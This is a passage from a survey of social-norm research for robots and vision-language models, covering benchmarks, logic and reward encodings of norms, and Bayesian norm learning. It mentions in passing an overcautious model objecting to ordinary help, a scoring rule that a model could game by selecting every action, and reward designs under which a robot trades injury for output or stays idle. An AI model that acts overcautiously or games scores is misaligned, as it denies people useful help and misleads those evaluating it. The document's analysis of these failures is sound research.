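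The comparison predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which took the LUDIUS household test. The difference between people and GPT-5.5 was 11 points on the real scenes and 20 on the generated ones. Since a robot will work in real places, a larger set of real pictures would be more useful than more generated ones.

Reference documents on social norms and proxemics helped weaker models more than stronger ones. On the generated scenes, they raised the score of ByteDance's Doubao from 60.3% to 69.2%, but GPT-5.5's score fell slightly. Nearly all the tested models did worse on distorted pictures, especially those with a fisheye effect.

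### RobotEQ's errors and its raters

The researchers grouped GPT-5.5's typical errors into four types:

- *Too forceful.* Children in a pharmacy reach for dangerous drugs. The model approved of the robot blocking their hands with its body, but the raters preferred a gentler approach.
- *Too cautious.* A man is changing his clothes with the bedroom door open. The model objected to the robot stepping outside and closing the door.
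- *Lacking social common sense.* A couple fall silent during marriage counselling. The model thought the robot should keep still, but the raters approved of it offering a drink or getting tissues ready.
- *Choosing the wrong place.* At an event with a photographer, the model chose a path far from the guests that would have put the robot in the picture.

The pharmacy example is debatable. Many parents would want a robot to block a child's hand if the child were about to swallow the drugs, and might think a gentle word would be too slow. GPT-5.5's answer counts as an error because the raters disagreed with it, and the raters were unusual in that they all had advanced degrees and a background in AI. The researchers also gave candidates 20 trial questions and kept the people whose answers best matched the majority's answers, which an expert had corrected.

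As with SocNavData2026, selecting raters for agreement can leave out people with sincere but unusual views. RobotEQ acknowledges that its raters lack cultural diversity and describes plans to recruit more widely.

Macro-F1 also doesn't measure how serious an error is. Suppose two robots each make ten mistakes in a hundred judgements. People will find the first useless if it wrongly rejects ten offers of help, but the second could kill ten patients if it wrongly approves of giving them someone else's tablets. The two robots could have similar scores, so developers who want to use such a model in a robot need separate error rates for dangerous, rude and merely unhelpful actions.

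### Videos and personal preferences

RobotEQ-Video, which the same research group released in September 2026, replaces the pictures with videos and sorts their content along 20 dimensions, such as people's gaze, their expressions and the state of objects. Video matters for actions that depend on what has just happened. For example, a picture of a woman beside an open door does not show whether she is holding it for the robot or about to close it.

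Che, Fang and Lian (2026), in *How to Learn from Videos through Recursive Self-Improvement for Socially Proactive Intelligence?*, used 2,146 videos from it, 928 of them real, with 17,544 candidate actions. They showed eight small open models eight frames from each video, and the models judged between 57.9% and 72.4% of the actions correctly. Qwen3-VL 8B had a Macro-F1 of 69.3%, close to its 70.4% on RobotEQ's pictures.

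They then had each model write itself a short piece of advice about a video before judging the actions, such as offering help if two people are struggling with a basket. The instructions for writing this advice began as a single sentence, which the model revised after seeing its mistakes. The model kept a revision only if this increased the number of judgements corrected minus the number spoiled. Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 70.3% to 76.2%, compared with 71.3% when the instructions were not revised. Che and colleagues acknowledge that they chose peak test results afterwards, which may exaggerate the benefit.

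All these labels describe what a group of people think, but a robot in a home works for particular people. *RobotEQ 3.0* (Zhang, Che and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 people a 78-item questionnaire about their background, personality, experience with robots and trust in them, then selected the ten whose answers differed most. Each of the ten looked at 1,800 scenes and, for each one, chose the robot actions they preferred from five socially acceptable ones. They chose 2.24 actions per scene on average, and their preferences varied considerably.

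The models had to predict each person's selection, with and without information from the questionnaire. The score is the average of an F-score, which measures how well the predicted actions match the person's selection, and the share of scenes in which the model picked at least one action the person had selected. With the questionnaire information, Qwen3.5-27B's score rose from 64.1% to 73.9%, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 54.6% to 71.4%.

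These gains are probably overstated. Zhang and colleagues tried several versions of each person's profile and reported the best one for each combination of person and model, so part of the improvement may be luck. The scoring rule is also easy to exploit, because a model that selected all five actions every time would always include one that the person liked. Given the average of 2.24 selections, its overall score would be between about 77% and 81%, higher than Qwen3.5-27B's best result. A profile could therefore raise a model's score just by leading it to select more actions. The dataset is still useful for studying how preferences differ, although ten people are too few to show which personality traits matter.

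### Answering before the scene is over

In most of these tests, a model can take in the whole scene before answering, but a robot has to decide while things are still happening. AIRIS, which Zhou and colleagues released in November 2026, tests this with 8,000 questions about 357 first-person clips from the internet. For each question, a model gets only the part of the clip up to that moment. They tested 45 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

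Each clip has four time anchors. Suppose the person wearing the camera is in a shop with a customer:

| Anchor | Meaning | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₀ | The first social cue appears | The customer looks at a high shelf | 2 s |
| T₁ | The intention becomes clear | The customer reaches for a box but cannot get it | 5 s |
| T₂ | The camera wearer responds | The camera wearer lifts the box down | 9 s |
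| T₃ | The exchange ends | The customer takes it and leaves | 12 s |

At 4 seconds, the right answer to the question of what the customer wants is "insufficient evidence", because the customer might only be reading the prices. Models often guessed instead, with family averages ranging from 26% to 51% of such questions. GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 57%, Gemini 3.7 Flash on 42% and Phi-4-Multimodal on 8%.

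A model could avoid early guesses by never committing itself, so Zhou and colleagues also measure how soon it finds the right answer:

score = (T₂ − p) / (T₂ − t) × (1 − g)

Here *t* is the time of the first question at or after T₁, *p* is the time from which the model's answers stay correct, and *g* is the share of earlier questions on which it guessed. Suppose questions come every second, starting at 3 seconds. If a model guesses at 4 seconds but not at 3, *g* is 0.5. If its answers are correct from 7 seconds on, it scores (9 − 7) / (9 − 5) × 0.5 = 0.25. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest average score, 0.237, and most models scored close to 0.1.

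An early guess can be useful. A shop assistant who suspects that a customer wants the box may move closer to be ready. Guessing becomes a fault when the robot acts on the guess in a way that would be awkward or dangerous if it were wrong. A test that let models give a confidence level with each answer would distinguish a useful hunch from a rash conclusion.

AIRIS also tests whether models can judge how the camera wearer should react. To get a reaction completely right, a model must correctly identify whether to engage, the kind of action, the specific action and, if the wearer should speak, the purpose of speaking. No model got more than 14.7% of reactions completely right.

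| Model | Separate decisions | Whether to engage (Macro-F1) | Complete reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HY-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | 68.8% | 48.5% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 65.5% | 60.5% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 53.0% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.9% | 26.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 44.9% | 12.6% | 14.4% |
| RynnBrain-30B-A3B | 41.0% | 24.5% | 14.7% |

The models that did best on complete reactions were among the worst at deciding whether to engage, probably because they hardly ever engaged. If holding back is right in 14.4% of cases, a model that always holds back would score 14.4% on complete reactions, since holding back requires no further decisions. Its Macro-F1 on whether to engage would be 0.144 / 1.144 = 12.6%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and two other models have exactly these two scores. The best result in the test is therefore hardly better than never engaging, and the models must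 have got almost no complete reactions right when they needed to act.

Models were much better at recognising social cues, where Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 93.6%. They also did well at judging whether people in finished exchanges had kept to norms of distance, movement and speech, where Qwen3-VL-32B scored 92.3%. Qwen3-VL-32B also had the highest score on detecting violations, but that score was only 58.9%. Most exchanges contain no violation, so a model can score well on the first of these two tasks by assuming that people always kept to the norms.

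Reasoning at length before answering made no difference to Qwen3.6-27B's overall accuracy and lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 6.4 points. It helped the models locate things in the picture but made them worse at questions where they should have waited for more evidence.

### Recordings of real robots

People with cameras can record first-person views, but they move and speak differently from robots. Two smaller benchmarks from 2025 use recordings of robots instead.

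*SocialNav-SUB* (2025) uses SCAND, a collection of recordings of robots moving among people. Each model receives the robot's view, with each pedestrian numbered, and an overhead map of their positions. It answers questions about where people are, how they are moving and how the robot should take account of them. The best model's answers often matched those people gave, but it did worse than a simple set of rules. A robot that already tracks people's positions may therefore gain little from using a vision-language model to locate them.

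The *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* contains about 400 videos of people talking to a robot, 3,600 minutes in all. Models did substantially worse than people at finding the robot's social errors, explaining them and suggesting something better. In one video, the robot repeatedly fails to respond, until the participant says "let's talk about wellness" and starts leading the conversation. To find the error, a model has to notice that the robot should have been leading, because no single sentence or gesture is rude.

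### From judging to acting

A model that judged every action correctly might still not behave well, because these tests supply the actions to be judged. A robot has to think of "close the door" itself, while doing another task. The models in NormAct had to do this in simulation, and they reached their goals far more often than they followed the norms.

*NormGym* (November 2026) provides more direct evidence on whether better judgement leads to better behaviour. It places a model among other agents, whose behaviour and sanctions can help it infer the local norms. The researchers trained the same model in several ways, then tested it on unseen norms similar to those in its training. Joint success means the model both completed the task and followed the norm.

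| Training | Task completed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 0% |
| Judging whether others follow a norm | 23.5% | 0% |
| Identifying the norm | 33.3% | 3.9% |
| Choosing actions that follow the norm | 43.1% | 2.0% |
| Choosing actions and judging others | not given | 13.7% |

Training the model only to judge others did not improve its own behaviour. Training it on actions alone made it much better at the task but barely better at following norms. Training it on both worked best, but it still failed more than six times out of seven. These results come from one model in one environment, and a stronger model might transfer more from judging to acting. They are still a good reason not to treat a high score on RobotEQ as evidence that a robot will behave well.

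The trained models in *NormGym* also hardly revised their beliefs about the norms after seeing how other agents behaved. By contrast, a person starting work in a new office soon notices that nobody takes phone calls at their desk, and goes into the corridor to make one.

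## Representing a norm so that a robot can use it

Someone who has learned to take phone calls in the corridor can state the norm, apply it in another office and drop it when the custom changes. A robot can do this only if its designers give it a way to represent norms. For example, engineers could encode the library norm "speak quietly, except to warn someone of danger" as a logical rule, a formula about sequences of events, a structured description of a situation, or a numerical penalty for breaking it.

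### What human norms demand of a robot

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* lists properties of human norms that a robot's representation of them should reproduce. A norm may prescribe, prohibit or permit an action, and the context activates it. Norms vary in how many people follow them and how strongly people demand them. When two norms conflict, the more strongly demanded one should usually take priority. Norms for the same place seem to form a network, with widely shared ones at the centre.

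Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, tested how context activates norms. They showed 119 participants pictures of everyday places, such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Depending on their group, participants had 60 seconds per picture to type what they were supposed to do there (prescriptions), allowed to do, or not allowed to do (prohibitions). Participants listed an average of 6.4 prescriptions per picture and 5.0 prohibitions. Of the ten most common prescriptions for each place, 87.5% appeared for that place alone, compared with 48.8% of the prohibitions.

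In a second experiment, 322 people judged 14 actions per picture, half drawn from the common answers for that place and half from those for other places. People took 1.09 seconds to confirm a prescription that belonged to the place and 1.33 seconds to confirm one from elsewhere, so the picture had probably already brought the local prescriptions to mind. They did not confirm local prohibitions faster (1.52 seconds, against 1.37 for those from elsewhere), perhaps because people think of a prohibition only when they consider the forbidden action.

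A robot entering a library could load a short list of things it should do there and check prohibitions only against the actions it is planning. Comparing every possible action with every norm would take far too much computing.

The eight places were very different, however, and people accepted about half of the prescriptions from the other places. People's lists of norms are also incomplete, so a designer who relied on them would miss norms that almost everyone accepts. Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, report that only 32% of people listed being quiet among the things one may do in a library. When shown the seven most common answers for the library, people accepted them 99% of the time.

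To study strength, Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, asked people to rank and rate English expressions. These are the average ratings from the last of four studies, with 190 people and a scale from 1 to 11:

| Prescription | Strength | Prohibition | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 5.4 | Frowned upon | 4.3 |
| Encouraged | 6.3 | Objectionable | 5.9 |
| Called for | 7.3 | Unacceptable | 7.3 |
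| Expected | 8.9 | Barred | 9.5 |
| Required | 10.3 | Forbidden | 10.6 |

People largely agreed on how to order the terms by strength, so a librarian can tell a robot that blocking a fire exit is worse than loud talking by calling the first "forbidden" and the second "frowned upon". But Malle leaves open whether the steps between the terms are equal. Until someone shows that they are, a robot can use the numbers assigned to the terms to rank norms, but has less reason to add them up.

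### Rules with exceptions and priorities

Logicians write norms with *deontic operators*: O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden. The library norm needs two rules and a priority:

- r₁: in_library, speaking ⇒ O quiet
- r₂: in_library, speaking, warning_of_danger ⇒ P ¬quiet
- r₂ > r₁

The symbol ¬ means "not". The double arrow marks a *defeasible* rule, whose conclusion holds unless a rule with higher priority defeats it. If both rules were strict, a robot shouting "Fire!" would be obliged to be quiet and also permitted not to be, which is a contradiction. The third line gives the warning priority. If the library introduces a noisy story hour for children, staff can add another rule without changing these.

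Rule r₂ permits a loud warning but does not require one. To make the robot give one, the designer has to add a rule such as "person_in_danger ⇒ O warn".

*Defeasible deontic logic* can also state what to do after a violation. The conclusion "O quiet ⊗ apologise" means that the robot must be quiet and, if it has not been, must apologise. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) applied this kind of rule to a simulated robot arm that pushed a cube across a grid of nine squares. The cube could enter the centre square only after checking in at a yellow square, and if it entered without doing so, the arm had to push it out.

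The researchers then changed the law partway through each of 400 runs, withdrawing any permission to be in the centre and ordering the cube back to its starting square. The cube was in the centre when the law changed in 152 runs, and the repair rule got it out by the next step in 114 of them. Each legal decision took 17 milliseconds, while planning an action took 12.5 seconds, so the logic hardly slowed the robot down.

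People can revise a norm just by saying something new. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) describes a system that turns people's statements into rules and works out which ones still apply. In the paper's example, Karli forbids the system to share her medical records, then allows it to tell her husband about her prescriptions. The system treats the later, narrower permission as an exception. If she later repeats "Do not share my medical records", the broad prohibition cancels the permission. But a narrow prohibition limits a broad permission regardless of which came first.

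These rules make sense for medical records but could be dangerous in a library. Suppose a librarian tells the robot that it may shout to warn people, and on exam day adds, "No raised voices today." The later, broader prohibition would cancel the permission to shout a warning, which the librarian surely did not intend. A designer could prevent this by giving rules about danger a priority that later statements can't override.

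Olson and colleagues also use norms only to limit what a system may do. An obligation makes an action permissible if the system was already planning it, but never gives the system a reason to act. In Ribino and Lodato's robot architecture, however, norms can add actions to a plan. In their example, a robot on its way to fetch a parcel apologises after bumping into someone, then gives up its seat at the post office when an elderly person arrives. The robot may ignore a norm that nobody expects it to follow, which resembles Bicchieri's condition that people follow a social norm only if they believe others expect them to.

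### Formulas about sequences

*Temporal logic* describes what must be true over the course of a run. It uses □ for "at every moment" and ◇ for "now or at some later moment". In this notation, the library norm is

□((library ∧ speaking ∧ ¬warning) → quiet)

where ∧ means "and". At every moment, if the robot is in the library and speaking, and is not warning anyone, it must be speaking quietly.

The duty to warn could be □(danger → ◇ warned), but a warning an hour late would satisfy that. *Signal temporal logic* adds time limits and measured quantities:

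- □(danger → ◇[0, 2 s] warned)
- □((library ∧ ¬warning) → loudness ≤ 50 dB)

The second formula gives a margin as well as a yes or no. If the limit is 50 decibels and a robot makes four remarks at 42, 47, 58 and 44 decibels, its margins are 8, 3, −8 and 6. The smallest is −8, so the robot breaks the norm by 8 decibels. If the third remark was a warning, the formula excludes it and the smallest margin is 3. Engineers can use the same formulas to check a robot's behaviour after training.

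Temporal logic is well suited to expressing duties that remain after a task is finished. The models in NormAct never returned the mop unless someone hinted at the norm. The formula □(took_mop → ◇[0, 10 min] returned_mop) expresses the duty they failed to meet, which is to return the mop within 10 minutes of taking it.

A formula of this kind handles violations less well. Once the robot has spoken too loudly, the formula is false for the whole run, even if the robot whispers afterwards, so the formula alone gives it no reason to lower its voice. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* describes a remedy by Kasenberg and Scheutz, whose algorithm assigns a penalty to each violated norm. The penalty is higher for stronger norms and longer violations, and the robot looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty.

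If a robot calculates the penalty for breaking a norm as the norm's strength times the duration of the violation, it can choose the wrong action. A ten-second shout that broke a norm of strength 0.5 would have a penalty of 5, while failing for one second to warn someone under a falling shelf, at strength 1, would have a penalty of only 1. A robot minimising the total penalty would therefore keep quiet.

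Exceptions are also more awkward than in deontic rules, because each one must be written into the formula. A library that made exceptions for a story hour, a café corner and a fire drill would soon have a formula its staff could not read.

### Structured descriptions of situations

NormBank, the collection whose norms hardly helped Gemini 3 Pro in NormAct, stores norms as labelled text. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, organised it around the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to theatre, in which people play roles in a setting. The library norm could look like this:

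| Setting | Behaviour | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Talk loudly | Role is visitor | Unexpected |
| Library | Talk loudly | Role is visitor AND behaviour is warning someone of danger | Expected |

The collection contains about 155,000 norms across 129 settings, with an average of 2.6 conditions per norm. Conditions can refer to a person's role, attributes such as age, other behaviour, or the surroundings, including the time of day and the country. The language model GPT-3 generated roles and behaviours for each setting, such as spitting at a dentist's. Paid annotators then produced the norms by describing situations in which each behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected.

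Combining conditions can reverse a judgement. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink it while working. A model that learned the effect of each condition separately would get the last case wrong.

Ziems and colleagues trained small language models to predict the labels for combinations of setting and behaviour absent from the training data. The best model was right 75.4% of the time. In a separate test, models had to supply the conditions that would make a label true. Human judges considered 46% of answers from the best of the trained models correct, and 61% of those from a version of GPT-3, but only 55% of the annotators' own entries. Some of that disagreement came from differences in knowledge. For example, one annotator labelled honouring one's ancestors at New Year normal because they knew of a Cambodian tradition,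 while another who did not know of it labelled the behaviour unexpected.

The dataset dates from 2022, and all its annotators lived in the United States. Its labels also don't separate injunctive norms from descriptive ones, because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will probably do.

A robot also needs a way to choose between entries. If it finds both rows of the table, it has no written rule that the longer description takes priority. A language model will often choose sensibly, but its designers cannot prove that it always will.

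### Costs inside a policy

The last option is to make loud speech expensive:

reward = task reward − w · (library) · (loud) · (not warning)

Each term in brackets is 1 if true and 0 if false, and *w* is the penalty for a violation. The norm influences the policy during training, but afterwards it is spread over the network's connections, so nobody can locate or edit it.

Numerical penalties work well when a robot is uncertain. Suppose a robot smells smoke but is unsure whether there is a fire, and the penalty is 1 point for a needless shout and 100 for a missed warning. If *p* is the probability of a fire, shouting is better when 100*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 1%. A logical rule that treated "fire" as true only above 50% would keep the robot quiet at a probability of 40%.

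Rolf, Crook and Steil object that adding rewards together lets later good conduct offset an injury. Suppose a library robot earns 1 point for each trolley of books it puts away and loses 100 for injuring someone. A careful robot handles 40 trolleys a day, while a fast one handles 60 but injures someone every ten days. Over ten days, the fast robot scores 500 points and the careful one 400.

| Over ten days | Careful robot | Fast robot |
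|---|---|---|
| Trolleys | 400 | 600 |
| Injuries | 0 | −100 |
| Total | 400 | 500 |

The 200 extra trolleys earn more points than the injury loses. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the result, but only until the fast robot became safer. If it injured someone every 100 days, it would score 5,000 over that time and the careful robot 4,000. A penalty of 100,000 could be too large. If even the careful robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone each day, it would lose an expected 100 points a day and gain only 40, so it would score highest by staying in its cupboard.

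Trial-and-error learning usually gives less weight to later rewards, which can keep a robot's later work from outweighing an injury. If each trolley earns 1 point but counts 1% less than the one before, all the work after an injury is worth at most 99 points, less than an injury penalty of 100. But the same discount reduces the penalty for an injury 500 trolleys in the future to less than 1 point, so the robot has almost no reason to avoid it when planning.

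Vamplew and Foale (2021) make the general case against a single reward number, disputing an argument by Silver and colleagues that maximising one is enough for intelligence. They consider the risk of unsafe or unethical behaviour unacceptable even where such a reward would produce intelligent behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single reward that depends only on the present situation cannot express most tasks with several objectives. There are therefore trade-offs that no choice of *w* can express.

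### Three ways to block the trade

The designer can treat a norm as a constraint, as with the protective distance, and discard every plan that is likely to injure someone before comparing the rest. This rules out the fast policy, so its extra trolleys no longer matter. Waldner and colleagues compared this approach with penalties. One version of their robot ignored the law, another received a penalty equal to half a square of progress towards the goal for each violation, and a third discarded plans that it predicted would break the law.

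| Treatment of the law | Reached the goal | Obeyed the rule about the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Paid a price | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discarded illegal plans | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Constraints produced the most compliance and the least success. The comparison exaggerates how much they reduce success, because breaking the law could turn a sign red, and the law-abiding robot then had to stop moving. A higher penalty for violations would probably also have produced more compliance. But constraints always risk leaving a robot with no acceptable plan. For example, when Racca and colleagues required a robot to obey every norm about waiting for a lift, it often had nowhere to stand.

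Under *lexicographic ordering*, the robot compares plans by risk of injury first and considers the number of trolleys only if the risks are equal, just as words in a dictionary are ordered by their second letter only when their first letters match. No number of trolleys can make up for any extra risk. The drawback is that even a tiny difference in risk decides the choice. The robot would give up 35 trolleys a day to reduce the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,001, and would choose not to move at all if it could. In practice, designers have to treat all risks below some threshold as equal, and choosing the threshold brings back part of the original problem.

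*Satisfiable needs.* A reward can stop growing once the robot has done enough. If only the first 40 trolleys a day count, the fast robot scores 400 − 100 = 300 over ten days and the careful one scores 400. Extra trolleys add nothing to the fast robot's score, so they can't offset the injury. But this works only if the careful robot can meet the target. If it managed only 25 trolleys a day, it would score 250, and the fast robot would again score higher.

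Scoring each robot by its least satisfied need fixes that problem. If safety counts as 0 after an injury and 1 otherwise, the fast robot scores 0 and the slow one scores 25/40, or about 0.63. But doing more than 40 trolleys doesn't raise a robot's score, however many are waiting. And once a robot has hurt someone, nothing it does in those ten days can improve its score, so it has no incentive to fetch help.

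Al-Husaini and Rolf (2021) tested a framework of this general kind, called MORE, with thresholds added. They wanted agents to pursue less urgent objectives whenever the opportunity arose. Weighted sums and a ranking of objectives failed to produce this behaviour across varied environments, and the results depended heavily on the exact reward values. MORE performed adequately in every case they tried. In *Getting Priorities Right* (2022), they used a related framework to stop an agent's curiosity from interfering with its more urgent needs. Neither experiment concerned social norms, so they are evidence about the mathematics more than about social behaviour.

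Non-linear scores are also harder to learn from. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a weighted sum reduces the problem to an ordinary one with a single reward, while non-linear scores complicate the algorithms because they cannot be applied to each step's reward separately. For example, if only the first forty trolleys of the day count towards the score, the robot has to keep track of how many it has already handled.

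Most norms do not need this protection. A library can reasonably accept a few loud words if they save a visitor an hour of searching, and a weight represents that tradeoff well. The stricter methods are worth using for the few harms, such as injury, that no amount of convenience can justify.

### How the encodings compare

| | Exceptions | Uncertain perception | Conflicts | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
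| Deontic rules | Add a rule and a priority | Usually need yes-or-no facts | Explicit priorities | Easy from clear instructions, hard from examples |
| Temporal logic | Rewrite the formula | Margins for measured quantities only | Needs added costs or priorities | Possible from recordings |
| Structured text | Add an entry | Depends on the model reading the scene | No fixed rule | Easy to collect, hard to check |
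| Costs | Add a condition or more examples | Weighs outcomes by probability | Trades one norm against another | Easy from ratings or rewards |

Deontic rules handle exceptions and conflicts best, but they depend on correct facts. Sarathy and colleagues attach an interval to each rule to show how well the evidence supports it. In their example, the rule that yelling is forbidden in a library gets [0.9, 1], and the rule that talking is forbidden gets [0.3, 0.6]. The intervals represent doubt about the norm, which is separate from the possibility that the robot is wrong about the scene.

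Waldner and colleagues measured how much errors in a robot's position estimates affect its compliance. Their robot predicted the cube's position from camera images with an average error of 3.1 cm, about a quarter of a square's width. It obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, compared with 93% for a version that received exact positions. Of the 129 times it concluded it had to remove the cube from the centre, 68 were false alarms. When the researchers told it to keep an extra 4 cm away, compliance rose to 88.7% and the robot reached the goal more often. A library robot could similarly aim for 45 decibels if the limit is 50.

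Even if a robot perceives everything perfectly, someone has to decide what the words in a rule refer to. The same runs scored 65.5% when the rule barred any part of the cube from crossing the centre square at any time, and 97.8% when it applied only to the middle of the cube, and only at rest. "Quiet" is just as ambiguous. It could refer to the volume of the loudest syllable or the average volume, measured at the robot or at the nearest reader's ear.

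### Combining language models with logic

The strengths of these encodings suggest a division of labour. In the library, it could work as follows:

1. A language model reads the house rules and proposes r₁, r₂ and the priority between them.
2. A librarian corrects and approves them.
3. A vision model reports the facts, such as that someone is standing under an unstable shelf.
4. The logic determines which actions are obligatory, permitted or forbidden.
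5. The planner chooses among the permitted actions.

The librarian's step is important because the robot will apply a wrong rule just as strictly as a right one. If the model leaves out the exception for danger, the robot will stay silent while the shelf falls. In NormBank, GPT-3 was good at suggesting roles and behaviours but often wrong about when a behaviour was acceptable. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but a library has so few rules that a person can read them all.

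Existing systems combine learned and symbolic parts in different ways. Waldner and colleagues wrote the rules for their experiment themselves, and the learned part predicted what each push would do. *EvoPlan* (2026) learns its norms from records of earlier robot operations, which are not labelled as good or bad behaviour. It approximates norms such as stopping at red lights or keeping a social distance with a single formula in signal temporal logic. A monitor checks the formula while the robot moves and makes the robot replan after a violation. Nobody has to write the rules, but bad behaviour that is common in the records could become part of the formula.

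*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes a link in the other direction, from logic to costs. It replaces each norm's verdict, such as "forbidden", with a degree of compliance, which a system that learns by small numerical adjustments can use. In the library example, 51 decibels would be a slight breach and 80 a serious one. However, if the system adds these degrees together, a long period of whispering could once again offset a scream.

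## Learning norms from people

A librarian can approve a robot's rules only after someone has put them into words. But people follow most norms without stating them, so the robot has to infer them from how people behave, how they correct each other, what they demonstrate and how they answer its questions.

### Watching a library

Suppose a robot spends a morning in a library to find out whether there is a norm of speaking quietly. It starts undecided, with a probability of 0.5. It assumes that 90% of visitors would whisper if the norm existed, and that 70% would whisper anyway, out of habit or because a friend is sitting next to them. After each observation, Bayes' rule updates the odds:

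new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norm)

| What the robot sees | Ratio | Odds | Probability of a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1 | 0.50 |
| Nine visitors whisper | (0.9/0.7)⁹ ≈ 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.91 |
| A tenth visitor talks loudly | 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33 | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| A reader tells her to be quiet | 0.3/0.02 = 15 | 48 | 0.98 |

The last row assumes that somebody objects to loud talk 30% of the time if there is a norm against it and 2% if there isn't. A single objection is then stronger evidence of a norm than nine whispers. If nobody had objected, the probability of a norm would have dropped to 0.70.

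The whispers are weak evidence of a norm because visitors may whisper out of habit. If 85% of visitors would whisper without a norm, nine whispers raise the probability of a norm to just 0.63. If 90% would, the same share as with a norm, the robot would learn nothing from whispering, however long it watched. The rebuke would still multiply the odds of a norm by 15.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, found that people infer norms from others' behaviour roughly as a Bayesian model would. They told 200 Americans several stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table while Casey looks on. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely after Bailey left the tray, and more likely again if Casey objected. For this story, three Bayesian models that included both norms and personal desires correlated with people's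 judgements at 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.38 for a model without desires. Desires matter because Casey may object simply from liking tidy tables, so two complaints from different people are better evidence of a norm than two from Casey.

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) applied the idea to a simulated community that picks apples beside a river. When an agent walks past an apple on someone else's land without picking it, it gives up a reward, and an observer can take this as a sign that picking it is prohibited. The same method can learn obligations, such as cleaning the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% polluted. The method needed far less experience than those that learn from sanctions by trial and error. But the observer has to know what the other agents want, or it may mistake an agent's dislike of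 apples for a norm.

### How well current models learn from others

People are good at learning from sanctions aimed at someone else. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes sanctions as signals to bystanders as well as rewards and punishments, and notes that by the age of two or three, children react negatively to people who break norms.

*NormGym* tests whether AI models can do the same. A newcomer has 200 steps in a simulated café, shop or similar place to work out one of 50 hidden norms while running its own errands. The norms are arbitrary, such as leaving by a particular door or queueing in a zigzag, so a model can't rely on what it has read. A red X visible to everyone appears on any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer then has to complete new errands without breaking the norm.

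| | Errand completed with no violation |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% |

The human score is based on the best human performance on each of 25 norms, so an average person would probably score lower. The errands themselves were easy, and Claude Opus 5 achieved 95.7% of its goals.

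The models learned most from their own violations, less from other agents' violations and almost nothing from watching agents comply. Every violation in this test brings a red X, so one unpunished move should be enough to refute a rule against it. GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this rule while other agents made 173 such moves without a red X, and revised it only after receiving a red X itself. Human participants mostly reported learning by watching others, or from both kinds of evidence.

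A library robot that learned like these models would have to disturb readers to find out what disturbs them. It would also get less feedback than the models got in the test, because real readers often say nothing or just look up from their books.

### Ranges of belief

The Bayesian robot needed guesses about how often people whisper and complain. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle (2017), in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, avoid such guesses by storing a range for each possible norm. For "talking is permitted in the library", the range [0, 1] means that the robot has no evidence. In its simplest form, the update moves both ends of the range towards each new answer:

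new end = (1 − w) × old end + w × a

Here *a* is 1 if the informant indicates that the action is permitted and 0 if not, and *w* is the weight the robot gives that informant. Suppose the range for running in the library is [0.40, 0.70]. A child runs past the shelves, which counts as indicating that running is permitted, with a weight of 0.02. The range becomes [0.41, 0.71]. A librarian then says that running is not allowed, with a weight of 0.3, and the range falls to [0.29, 0.49].

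Sarathy and colleagues tested the method on survey answers about photographs of a library and a boardroom. Two simulated robots received the answers in order, as if walking from one room to the other. The first always knew where it was, while the second was unsure near the doorway.

| Is it permitted? | People who said yes | First robot | Second robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
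| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Drinking in the library | No data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

Near the doorway, the second robot counted some boardroom answers as evidence about the library. Its range for talking in the library is therefore narrower than the first robot's, but no longer contains the true figure of 42%. It also produced an estimate for drinking in the library, although nobody had given it an answer about that.

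The width of a range depends on how much evidence the robot has, not on whether people agree. All ten ranges that the first robot learned are 0.36 to 0.38 wide, whether everyone permitted the action or opinion was split. Disagreement shows up only as a range near the middle. The test gave every informant the same weight, so it did not examine how well the method handles unreliable ones. In a related test, Sarathy and colleagues used 30 people's judgements to teach the algorithm that running is fine on a jogging path but not in a library.

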